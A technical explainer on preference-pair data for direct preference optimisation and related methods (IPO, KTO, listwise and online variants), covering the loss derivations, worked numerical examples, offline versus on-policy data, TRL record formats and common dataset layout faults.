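# Preference data for direct preference optimisation: what the offline and online versions need

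## How DPO learns from a pair of responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was then the usual way of fitting a model to people's preferences. They described reinforcement learning from human feedback as complex and often unstable.

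In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert recalls that the DPO paper appeared in May 2023 and that developers needed until about the autumn to find the data and settings that gave good results. The method then spread quickly. Lambert names Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2, all from 2025, as models whose makers used DPO or a close variant, though he thinks it can produce a solid model rather than the best one.

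Much of what a DPO dataset has to contain follows from the mathematics of the method, and the mathematics starts from the older procedure.

### From imitation to comparison

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) after a stretch of text. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Researchers call this distribution over responses the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

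Pretraining on a large body of text produces a policy that continues documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to answer requests. Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. The model learns by imitation, so someone has to produce the responses. Rafailov and colleagues observe that people often find it easier to judge which of two responses is better than to write an expert response. A comparison also gives the model an example of what to avoid. They describe a misconception held by half the population. A model should learn that the misconception exists, but it should not state it as fact in half of its answers about it.

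Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on such judgments. Developers start with SFT, then sample two responses to each prompt from the SFT model, ask people which one is better, and fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model is a network that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. It is often the SFT model with an extra layer on top. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy until its responses score well under the reward model.

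Fitting scores to comparisons requires an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward lead of 1 gives a response about a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 about 95%, so the model allows for some labels that favour the lower-reward response. It also assumes that a single hidden reward underlies all the labels. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) counts this among the weaknesses of conventional DPO, because annotators differ and the majority's preferences tend to override those of the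 minority.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to both doesn't change the result.

With a reward model in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses from the policy; it is zero when the two models agree. The setting beta ($\beta$) controls how much the penalty weighs. Without the penalty, the policy can wander off to responses on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The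 price of the whole arrangement is several large models to train and constant sampling from the policy while it trains.

### From the objective to the loss

DPO keeps the objective but removes the reward model and the sampling. Its derivation has four steps, and the third explains why the data has the form it does.

*Solve for the best policy.* For one prompt, the objective asks for the policy that maximises the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into minimising the average of

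$$\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log g(y \mid x), \qquad g(y \mid x) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $g$ is the reference model's distribution after a reweighting by reward. Its values do not add up to one, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum over all possible responses, the partition function

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

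makes it one. The quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence between the policy and this normalised distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on the policy at all. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A smaller beta makes the best policy favour the higher-reward response more strongly. If the reference model gives two responses the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.2, then at a beta of 0.1 the best policy makes the better response $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. At a beta of 0.5, the better response is only about 1.5 times as likely.

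*Turn the formula round.* Researchers knew this solution before DPO, but it was hard to use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it so that the reward stands alone on the left:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

*Put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model.* The model needs only the difference between the rewards of the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$. Both answer the same prompt, so the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ occurs in both rewards and subtracts away:

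$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

*Fit the policy to the labels.* Replace the unknown best policy with the trainable one, $\pi_\theta$, and ask for the parameters $\theta$ that make the observed labels most probable. The result, averaged over the dataset, is the DPO loss:

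$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is a response's implicit reward, which is beta times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The policy also serves as its own reward model, hence the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

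Both responses in a DPO pair must answer the same prompt so that the $Z(x)$ terms cancel in the third step. If the chosen response answered prompt A and the rejected response answered prompt B, the difference of rewards would contain $\beta \log Z(A) - \beta \log Z(B)$, which nobody can compute. The prompt is everything that comes before the response. In the dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues used, each record is a conversation that ends in two alternative replies, and the shared conversation is the prompt. DPO can also use rankings of more than two responses. Rafailov and colleagues show that $Z(x)$ also drops out under the Plackett-Luce model, which generalises Bradley-Terry to complete rankings of several responses, provided that all the responses answer one prompt.

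The absolute level of the reward disappears along with $Z(x)$, so a pair of excellent responses and a pair of poor ones can have exactly the same loss. This is harmless for the RLHF objective. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same best policy. In a dataset, though, a "chosen" label means only that the response was preferred to the other one in its pair.

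The DPO derivation is exact when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the policy can represent any distribution over responses. In practice, training uses a finite dataset and stops short of the optimum. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, point out that no theory establishes how much the expected reward rises when the DPO loss falls. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that the model is good.

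### The gradient, and one pair in numbers

Training proceeds by small steps against the gradient of the loss, which is the average over pairs of

$$-\beta\; \underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r) - \hat r(x,y_c)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\; \nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. The log of a ratio is a difference of logs, so the last factor pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The weight in front lies between 0 and 1. It approaches 1 when the implicit rewards rank the pair the wrong way round by a wide margin, and 0 when they already rank it correctly by a wide margin, so the pairs that the policy has yet to learn dominate each update. (An appendix of the 2023 paper prints the two log-ratios in the opposite order, which would reverse the weighting. The main text has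 them right, and Lambert's line-by-line derivation agrees with it.)

The weight is important. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without the weight. A model trained this way to summarise forum posts wrote the word "when" over and over.

This example uses a single pair and a beta of 0.1, the paper's default. The numbers are natural logs of each whole response's probability, which are large and negative because that probability is a product of many token probabilities.

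| Response | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −38 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −35 | −39 | −4 | −0.4 |

The margin between the implicit rewards is 0.2 − (−0.4) = 0.6. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the policy now implies a 65% chance that the judge prefers the chosen response. The loss is −log 0.646, or about 0.44, and the gradient weight is σ(−0.6), or about 0.35. Before the first update, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every pair has a margin of 0, a loss of about 0.69 and a weight of 0.5. Training has since raised this pair's margin and so reduced its weight. If the margin had fallen to −0.6, the loss would be about 1.04 and the weight about 0.65.

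Under the reference model, the rejected response was about 150 times ($e^5$) as probable as the chosen one. The chosen response is now nearly three times as probable as the rejected one under the policy. That reversal is desirable, but the loss depends only on the combined change of 6 in the log-probabilities relative to the reference model. The loss would be the same if the log-probabilities had moved to −42 for the chosen response and −43 for the rejected one, even though the chosen response would then be less probable than before (likelihood displacement).

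Beta determines how soon a pair counts as learned. Rafailov and colleagues set it to 0.5 for summarisation. At that value, the same change of 6 gives a margin of 3, a loss of about 0.05 and a weight of about 0.05, so the pair has little further effect on the policy. A high beta therefore keeps the policy near the reference model, because a modest shift is enough to make the loss small, while a low beta lets the policy move further away.

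DPO computes the loss for a pair from only four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two responses under the model being trained and under a fixed reference model. Lambert advises computing the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training, and storing them, which he says cuts peak memory by about half. This is one advantage of having all the responses before training starts.

### What the 2023 paper asks of the data

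In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues describe, developers sample two responses to each prompt from the reference model and have people label which is better. They then train a model to minimise the DPO loss on the labelled pairs, using the same reference model and a suitable beta. Rafailov and colleagues add that, in practice, developers would rather reuse public preference data than generate and label their own. If the SFT model that generated the public responses is available, it should serve as the reference model. If it is not, Rafailov and colleagues first run SFT on the chosen responses and use the resulting model as the reference, to narrow the gap between the unknown source of the data and the reference model in the loss.

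The loss formula doesn't require any of this. It accepts any two responses to the same prompt, and Lanchantin and colleagues count it as an advantage of DPO that another model can write them. The advice comes from the objective behind the formula. The KL penalty in RLHF averages over everything the policy might write, whereas the DPO loss evaluates the policy only on the responses in the dataset. When those responses resemble what the reference model writes, the dataset gives information about the responses the policy is likely to write. When they don't, the loss can fall while the policy's usual responses change in ways the preference labels don't cover.

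The paper's own experiments cover three degrees of closeness between data and model:

- For film reviews with positive sentiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews from the IMDb site, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, and formed all six possible pairs from each four, which makes 150,000 pairs. A sentiment classifier, not a person, decided which continuation won. The responses came from the very model that DPO then trained.
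- For summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), they reused human comparisons from earlier research. The summaries came from a different SFT model with similar training.
- For dialogue they used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of 170,000 conversations, in which an unidentified large model had written both replies. No matching SFT model existed, so they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the chosen replies and started from there.

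DPO did well on all three tasks. In the sentiment task, it reached a higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model. In summarisation, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above the human-written reference about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. In dialogue, DPO was the only computationally efficient method tested that improved on the chosen replies in the test set. These results show that DPO can work with responses from another model, but they don't show how much performance it loses by using them, because the task, the base model and the judge changed along with the source of the responses.

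As the sentiment task also shows, DPO doesn't need a reward model during training, but it does need preference labels. These can come from a person, another language model, an automatic checker or a reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues, for instance, had a reward model score several responses to each everyday request, then used the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.

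### Offline does not mean off-policy

Two facts about a preference set are easy to confuse: when the comparisons date from, and who wrote the responses.

In offline training, every comparison exists before the first update, while in online training the policy writes new responses and a judge compares them as training goes on. Iterative training, which falls between the two, samples and labels a large batch, trains on it, then repeats with the updated model. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the whole range by the number of updates, *s*, between refreshes of the model that writes the responses. Fully online training has *s* = 1 and offline training has *s* = ∞. They also ran DPO with refreshes every 5, 10 or 100 updates, which they call semi-online.

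Preference data is on-policy when its responses come from the model being trained or a very recent copy of it, and off-policy when they come from any other source, such as a stronger model, a person or a much older version of the same model.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, use "off-policy" and "on-policy" for where the training text comes from, and "offline" and "online" for whether training uses a fixed dataset or keeps gathering fresh data. *BPO* (2024) also warns that online learning is not equivalent to on-policy learning. Many other papers treat the two distinctions as one. According to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), a preference set that stays fixed throughout training makes the data "purely offline and off-policy". Liu and colleagues write that online DPO ensures on-policy learning. *3D-Properties*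 (2024) classes the original DPO work as off-policy because it used the Helpful and Harmless data, but this is true only of the DPO paper's dialogue experiment and not of its sentiment experiment.

Laid side by side, the cases look like this:

| Training data | When the responses date from | Who wrote them | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, film reviews | Before training | The policy's own starting model | Offline, on-policy at the start |
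| Rafailov and colleagues, summaries | Before training | A similar SFT model | Offline, somewhat off-policy |
| Rafailov and colleagues, dialogue | Before training | An unidentified model | Offline, off-policy |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, *s* = ∞ | Before training | The policy's own starting model | Offline, on-policy at the start |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, *s* = 10 | Refreshed every 10 updates | A copy a few updates old | Semi-online, nearly on-policy |
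| Lanchantin and colleagues, *s* = 1 | Every update | The current policy | Online, on-policy |

A developer who samples responses from the SFT model, has them labelled and then trains that same model on them has on-policy data only for the first update. Each later update moves the policy a little further from the model that wrote the responses, while the responses stay the same. How far off-policy the data becomes depends on the length of training and on how far beta lets the policy move.

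An online or iterative loop can also contain off-policy text. Liu and colleagues describe DNO, a method that compares the current policy's responses with each other and with those of a teacher model, so one response in a new pair may come from the teacher. The form of iterative DPO that *3D-Properties* describes starts with an existing preference dataset and adds newly labelled pairs each round, so the original off-policy pairs remain in the dataset.

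The loss is the same in all these cases. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), discussing earlier research, says that an offline algorithm in effect works as an online one when its data is continually updated. "Offline DPO" and "online DPO" therefore refer to two ways of supplying pairs, and authors define the boundary between them differently. *Humanline* (2025) uses "online DPO" for a procedure that samples new responses once every 1,024 prompts, or every 32 updates. By Lanchantin and colleagues' definition, this is semi-online training with *s* = 32.

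## The record layout each algorithm requires

An offline DPO run starts from a file of preference pairs, and an online run starts from a file of prompts. Several related methods start from single labelled responses, rankings or numerical scores. A developer who collects data before choosing a method may find that the method can't use it, or can use it only after most of the judge's work is discarded.

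The field names below come from TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for fine-tuning language models, and are listed in its *Dataset formats and types*.

| Method | What one record holds | TRL fields | Why the loss needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Prompt, chosen response, rejected response | `prompt`, `chosen`, `rejected` | The loss subtracts one implicit reward from another, for the same prompt |
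| Identity preference optimisation (IPO) | The same | The same | The loss fits the same difference to a fixed target |
| DPO with ties | The same, plus a tie flag | No standard type | Wins and ties have separate probability formulas |
| Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) | Prompt, one response, good/bad label | `prompt`, `completion`, `label` | The loss compares one response with a reference point shared by a batch |
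| Listwise losses | Prompt, several responses, their order | No standard type | The loss uses the probability of the whole order |
| Reward distillation and other score-based losses | Prompt, responses, a score for each | No standard type | The scores serve as targets or weights |
| Online DPO | Prompt alone | `prompt` | The policy writes the responses and a judge compares them |

TRL's DPO trainer runs IPO when `loss_type="ipo"` is set, so the same data file works for both methods, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* (documentation current at TRL release 1.10.0). The trainers for KTO and online DPO are in the library's experimental part. For online DPO, the developer must supply, in addition to the data file, either a judge that compares two responses or one or more reward functions that score them, but not both, according to Hugging Face's *Online DPO Trainer*.

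Other software gives the same fields different names. NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL*, a guide to the company's training library, uses `prompt`, `chosen_response` and `rejected_response`. Fireworks AI's *Cookbook*, written for a commercial training service, accepts `input`, `preferred_output` and `non_preferred_output`. Converting data between these formats mostly means renaming and nesting fields.

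TRL also accepts pairs without a `prompt` field. Both `chosen` and `rejected` then contain the whole conversation, and the library detects where the prompt ends. Hugging Face recommends an explicit prompt for DPO. Each field can hold plain text or a list of messages, each with a role (such as user or assistant) and content.

### One prompt, four responses

Suppose a judge scores four responses to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" out of ten. Response A gets 9, B gets 7, C gets 4 and D gets 2. A developer could store the result in any of these forms:

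| Form | Records | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Scored list | One list: A 9, B 7, C 4, D 2 | None |
| Ranking | One list: A, B, C, D | The gaps between the scores and their overall level |
| All pairs | Six: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, C over D | The same as for the ranking |
| Best against worst | One: A over D | B, C and all the scores |
| Unpaired labels, cut at 5 | Four: A good, B good, C bad, D bad | The order within the good and the bad |
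| Prompt-only | One prompt | All four responses and their scores |

The records for "A over B" and "A over D" look alike, although the score gap is 2 points in the first and 7 in the second. C is the chosen response in one pair, although the judge gave it only 4 out of 10. Four responses with scores of 9, 8, 7 and 6 would produce the same ranking and the same six pairs, but their unpaired labels would differ because all four would count as good. Unpaired labels therefore keep some of the information about absolute scores that comparisons discard, but lose the finer order.

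Storing the scored list takes almost no extra space, and every other form can be derived from it. Which of the six pairs to train on is a separate question, and the choice affects the trained model.

### IPO and its fixed target

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proposed IPO because DPO handles one-sided labels poorly. If judges always prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model can match them only with an infinite difference in reward. The best policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero, however strong the KL penalty. Judges may agree only 80% of the time, but most datasets hold a single label for each pair, so every preference looks unanimous.

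IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2, \qquad h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

The quantity $h$ is the chosen response's change in log-probability from the reference model minus the rejected response's change. The setting $\tau$ corresponds to beta in DPO. In the earlier example, the chosen response had gained 2 and the rejected one had lost 4, so $h$ was 6. With $\tau$ at 0.1, the IPO target for $h$ is 5, so the loss is 1 and the next update reduces $h$. DPO would continue to increase $h$ at any beta, by ever smaller amounts.

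The difference can be stated more exactly when several judges label the same pair. If a share $p$ of them prefer the first response and each vote is stored as a separate record, then for that pair considered on its own, the DPO loss is lowest at $h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and the IPO loss at $h = \frac{2p-1}{2\tau}$. With $\beta$ and $\tau$ both at 0.1 and 80% agreement, these values are about 13.9 and 3. At full agreement, the IPO value is 5 and the DPO value is infinite. Both methods can use disagreement among judges if the file keeps the individual votes instead of only the majority label.

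IPO can't use the size of a quality gap, because it sets the same target for A over B as for A over D. The set of pairs still matters because the separations add up. The value of $h$ for A over C equals its value for A over B plus its value for B over C, so the six pairs can't all meet a target of 5. The best compromise puts neighbours in the ranking 2.5 apart and A and D 7.5 apart. If the file held only the best-against-worst pair, IPO would put A and D 5 apart and have no target for B or C.

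Only the larger figure agrees with IPO's theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive the loss by assuming that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from one distribution, and picking the best and worst of four breaks that assumption. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the policy that IPO aims for as an explicit function of the preferences, the reference model and how responses are sampled. So two files built from the same judgments can produce different policies, even with unlimited data.

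A fixed target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy can reach zero IPO loss on a pair and still give the rejected response the higher probability, if the reference model favoured it by more than the target. In the numerical example, the reference model favoured the rejected response by 5 on the log scale. With $\tau$ at 0.2 the target is 2.5, so at zero loss the rejected response would still be about 12 times as probable as the chosen one. IPO doesn't prevent likelihood displacement either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities and not the probability of each.

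In the original IPO paper, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared IPO with DPO on toy problems with three or four possible actions, not on language models. DPO converged on a single action for every value of $\tau$ they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as $\tau$ rose. In a case with circular preferences, IPO favoured an action that beat each of the others 75% of the time, while DPO favoured one that beat a single rival 99% of the time but lost to the other two more than half the time. These results support the argument about one-sided labels but don't measure the benefit on real text.

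### KTO and single responses

KTO does without the second response. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based its loss on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Write $r$ for a response's implicit reward without the factor beta. The loss for one record is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\big(1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big) & \text{if the response is good} \\ \lambda_U\big(1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\big) & \text{if it is bad} \end{cases}$$

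Here $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are weights for good and bad responses, and $z_0$ is the reference point. DPO compares the two responses in a pair with each other, whereas KTO compares each response with $z_0$, which represents the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. If the policy raises the probability of good responses through a crude general change, $z_0$ rises too and the loss hardly improves. To improve the loss further, the policy has to raise the probability of good responses by more than it moves overall.

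Suppose $z_0$ is 1, beta is 0.1 and both weights are 1. A good response whose log-probability has risen by 2 has a loss of 1 − σ(0.1), or about 0.48. A bad response whose log-probability has fallen by 4 has a loss of 1 − σ(0.5), or about 0.38. Neither calculation involves the other response, so the two can answer different prompts.

Calculating $z_0$ exactly would require constant sampling from the policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead estimate it from each microbatch, the small group of records that a processor handles at one time. They match every prompt with the response to the next prompt in the group, average the values of $r$ for these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. Each microbatch therefore needs at least two records. A prompt's own response would give a poor estimate, because people often select such responses for being notably good or bad. When the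 team removed $z_0$ from the loss, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 4 points.

DPO's gradient gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong, whereas in KTO a record's influence shrinks as $r$ moves far from $z_0$ in either direction. KTO's weighting protects against mislabelled records, which often look like extreme errors, but Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that it may also lead KTO to ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

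Good and bad records need not be equally common. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the weights so that the total weight of the good records ($\lambda_D$ times their number) is between 1 and 1.5 times that of the bad ones ($\lambda_U$ times their number). With one good response for every ten bad ones, $\lambda_U$ would be 1 and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. They suggest giving the bad records more total weight than the good ones for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters more.

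In their experiments, KTO did at least as well as DPO on most comparisons. They trained one SFT model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and measured 40.0% on GSM8K after DPO and 53.5% after KTO with the same pairs split into single responses. With only one response kept for each prompt, KTO reached 50.0%. On OpenAssistant, the one-response version of KTO used 72% less data than DPO and won 63% of comparisons with the SFT targets, against 60% for DPO. The confidence intervals for those two win rates overlap, so it is safer to conclude that KTO lost little without pairs. Later researchers have applied KTO beyond ordinary chat. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, uses its single-response labels to make reasoning models more factual.

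KTO cannot use a preference between two good responses. In the running example, A and B have the same label, so nothing in the loss favours A over B.

### Rankings and scores

A listwise loss takes the four responses together. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a judge picks the best of the four, then the best of the remaining three, and so on. Writing $s$ for the implicit reward of each response, the loss is

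$$-\log\left(\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}+e^{s_C}+e^{s_D}} \cdot \frac{e^{s_B}}{e^{s_B}+e^{s_C}+e^{s_D}} \cdot \frac{e^{s_C}}{e^{s_C}+e^{s_D}}\right)$$

Before training, all four implicit rewards are zero, so each of the 24 possible orders is equally likely and the loss is log 24, or about 3.18. The formula does not use scores. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two lists, one with scores of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other with scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. A ranking loss treats them identically, although the second list is close to a three-way tie.

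The same team compared seven losses on lists of eight responses, scored using a reward model. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters, and a larger language model compared its output with the SFT targets. For summaries of Reddit posts, the Plackett-Luce loss and DPO on all pairs both won about 67% of the time. For dialogue, they won 43% and 45% respectively. A developer with rankings therefore has little reason to look for a listwise trainer instead of expanding each ranking into pairs.

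Scores helped only in some uses. The simplest form of reward distillation fits each response's implicit reward directly to its score, with a loss of $(\text{score} - s)^2$. It was the weakest of the seven losses, winning 40% of the summary comparisons and 22% of the dialogue comparisons. Liu, Qin and colleagues conclude that scores without comparisons are insufficient. The running example suggests a more specific cause. If the scores are divided by ten and beta is set to 0.05, as they set it, the policy must make D about 55 times ($e^4$) as probable as under the reference model to match its score of 0.2, even though D is the worst response. The implicit reward leaves out the term $\beta \log Z(x)$, so a raw score is the wrong target. Fitting the difference between two responses' implicit rewards to the difference between their scores avoids this problem because the term cancels.

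Scores were more useful as weights. The LiPO-λ loss sums DPO's loss over all pairs, multiplying each pair's loss by a weight that grows with the difference in score and with the importance of the two positions in the policy's current ranking. If the policy already ranks the four responses correctly, the pair A and D gets about 4.6 times the weight of A and B and about 35 times the weight of C and D. LiPO-λ won 68% of the summary comparisons and 48% of the dialogue comparisons. Human raters preferred its summaries 40% of the time, compared with 19% for DPO and 16% for the Plackett-Luce loss.

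### Which conversions are possible

A scored list can be converted into any of the other forms, and deleting everything except the prompts turns any form into a prompt-only set. Most conversions in the opposite direction require new responses or new judgments.

The function `unpair_preference_dataset()`, described in Hugging Face's *Data Utilities*, splits preference pairs into unpaired records. It turns two pairs into four rows, labelling each chosen response `True` and each rejected one `False`. The KTO experiments used the same rule, which Ethayarajh and colleagues call naive, since a rejected response may still be good. Splitting only the pair A over D gives sensible labels, but splitting all six pairs gives twelve rows in which B is labelled good twice and bad once, and C good once and bad twice. When scores are available, labelling each response by whether its score passes a threshold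 avoids such contradictions. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest doing this and giving extreme scores more weight.

Unpaired records can form pairs only where one prompt has both a good and a bad response. If A and B are labelled good and C and D bad, a developer can make four pairs: A over C, A over D, B over C and B over D, but can't recover the preferences for A over B or C over D. Feedback from a deployed product usually gives one response for each prompt, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so it may contain no pairs. Hugging Face's conversion table accordingly lists no conversion from unpaired to preference data.

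Ordinary DPO can't pair a good response to one prompt with a bad response to another, because the $Z(x)$ terms no longer cancel. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes a separate method that contrasts responses across different prompts.

### Layout faults and how they show

Every DPO pair starts with a loss of ln 2, about 0.693, and most badly laid-out records do too. A normal starting loss is therefore weak evidence that the layout is correct, and the developer has to check the exact text that the trainer passes to the model.

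Checking that the margins are zero at the start catches stored reference-model log-probabilities that came from a different model, tokenizer or prompt format. Fireworks AI advises recalculating the log-probabilities whenever the base model changes.

A common fault is to repeat the prompt at the start of each response when the file already has a `prompt` field, so the model sees the question twice. In DPO, the repeated question adds the same log-probability to both responses, so it cancels. The loss looks normal, but the model learns to answer questions that appear twice, which users will never send. KTO and the extra SFT loss that some trainers apply to chosen responses have no second response to cancel the repeated question, so the model may learn to repeat questions before answering them. The duplicate is easy to see in a decoded record.

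Errors with chat templates are harder to notice. Each family of chat models expects its own markers around each turn of a conversation. TRL adds these automatically to records stored as messages, but not to plain text. If the markers are missing or belong to another model, both responses get unusually low log-probabilities under the reference model. After training, the model may output stray markers or fail to stop. TRL also formats the same message differently depending on the dataset type. It ends a prompt-only record with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, but ends a language-modelling record with an end-of-text marker, after which no reply should follow.

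If the chosen and rejected responses are formatted differently, the policy can learn to tell them apart by format. TRL's `rewards/accuracies` metric is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. A rapid rise to nearly 100% is a warning sign if the model's own responses don't improve. Fireworks AI tells developers to start both sequences with an identical prompt.

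Truncation can remove the passage the judge preferred. Suppose the limit is 4,096 tokens, the prompt takes up 3,900, and two solutions to a problem share their first 200 tokens. Cutting off the end leaves the same 196 tokens of each, so the pair's loss stays at 0.693 throughout training and its gradient is zero. When only the longer response exceeds the limit, it loses its conclusion and its end-of-text marker, and the comparison is no longer the one the judge made. For models that also take images, Hugging Face warns that truncation can remove image tokens and cause errors, and recommends setting `max_length` to `None`.

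If a multi-turn record has no explicit prompt, TRL's `extract_prompt()` uses all the opening turns that both conversations share as the prompt and treats everything after them as the response. When the conversations diverge before the last turn, for example at the assistant's first reply, the "responses" include later user messages, and the trainer may score the policy on text that it should never write. A developer can recognise this problem when a `chosen` or `rejected` field contains several messages instead of the expected one. Supplying one of the two histories as an explicit prompt doesn't solve it, since the other final reply answered a different conversation. The developer can cut both conversations after the first turn that differs, but only if the judge's preference applies to that turn.

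Reasoning models write a trace of intermediate steps before the final answer, but many older datasets contain only final answers. Training a reasoning model on these datasets gives it responses in a form it doesn't normally produce, and may teach it to answer without reasoning. If only one response in each pair has a trace, the presence of the trace becomes the easiest difference to learn. Low log-probabilities at the start of training and a sharp drop in response length during training are both signs of this fault. Hugging Face describes a message format for OpenAI's GPT OSS models that puts the trace in a separate `thinking` key beside `content`, so a script that copies only `content` loses the trace without an error. Records with tool use can lose data in a similar way, as they need the tool calls, the tools' replies and a `tools` column that lists the available tools.

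### Ties

A preference pair has no field for "equally good", so software that converts raw judgments into pairs needs a rule for ties. NVIDIA's NeMo RL guide includes sample code for HelpSteer3, a dataset that records the overall preference between two responses as a signed number. When the number is zero, the code copies the first response into both `chosen` and `rejected`.

The two implicit rewards are then equal whatever the policy does, so the margin is always 0, the loss is always ln 2, and the gradient is zero. The record uses computation but contributes nothing to training, and the second response is lost from the file. These records also distort the training log. If a tenth of the pairs are ties of this kind, the average loss can't fall below about 0.07, and TRL's accuracy measure can't exceed 90% because the chosen reward is never higher than the rejected one in those pairs.

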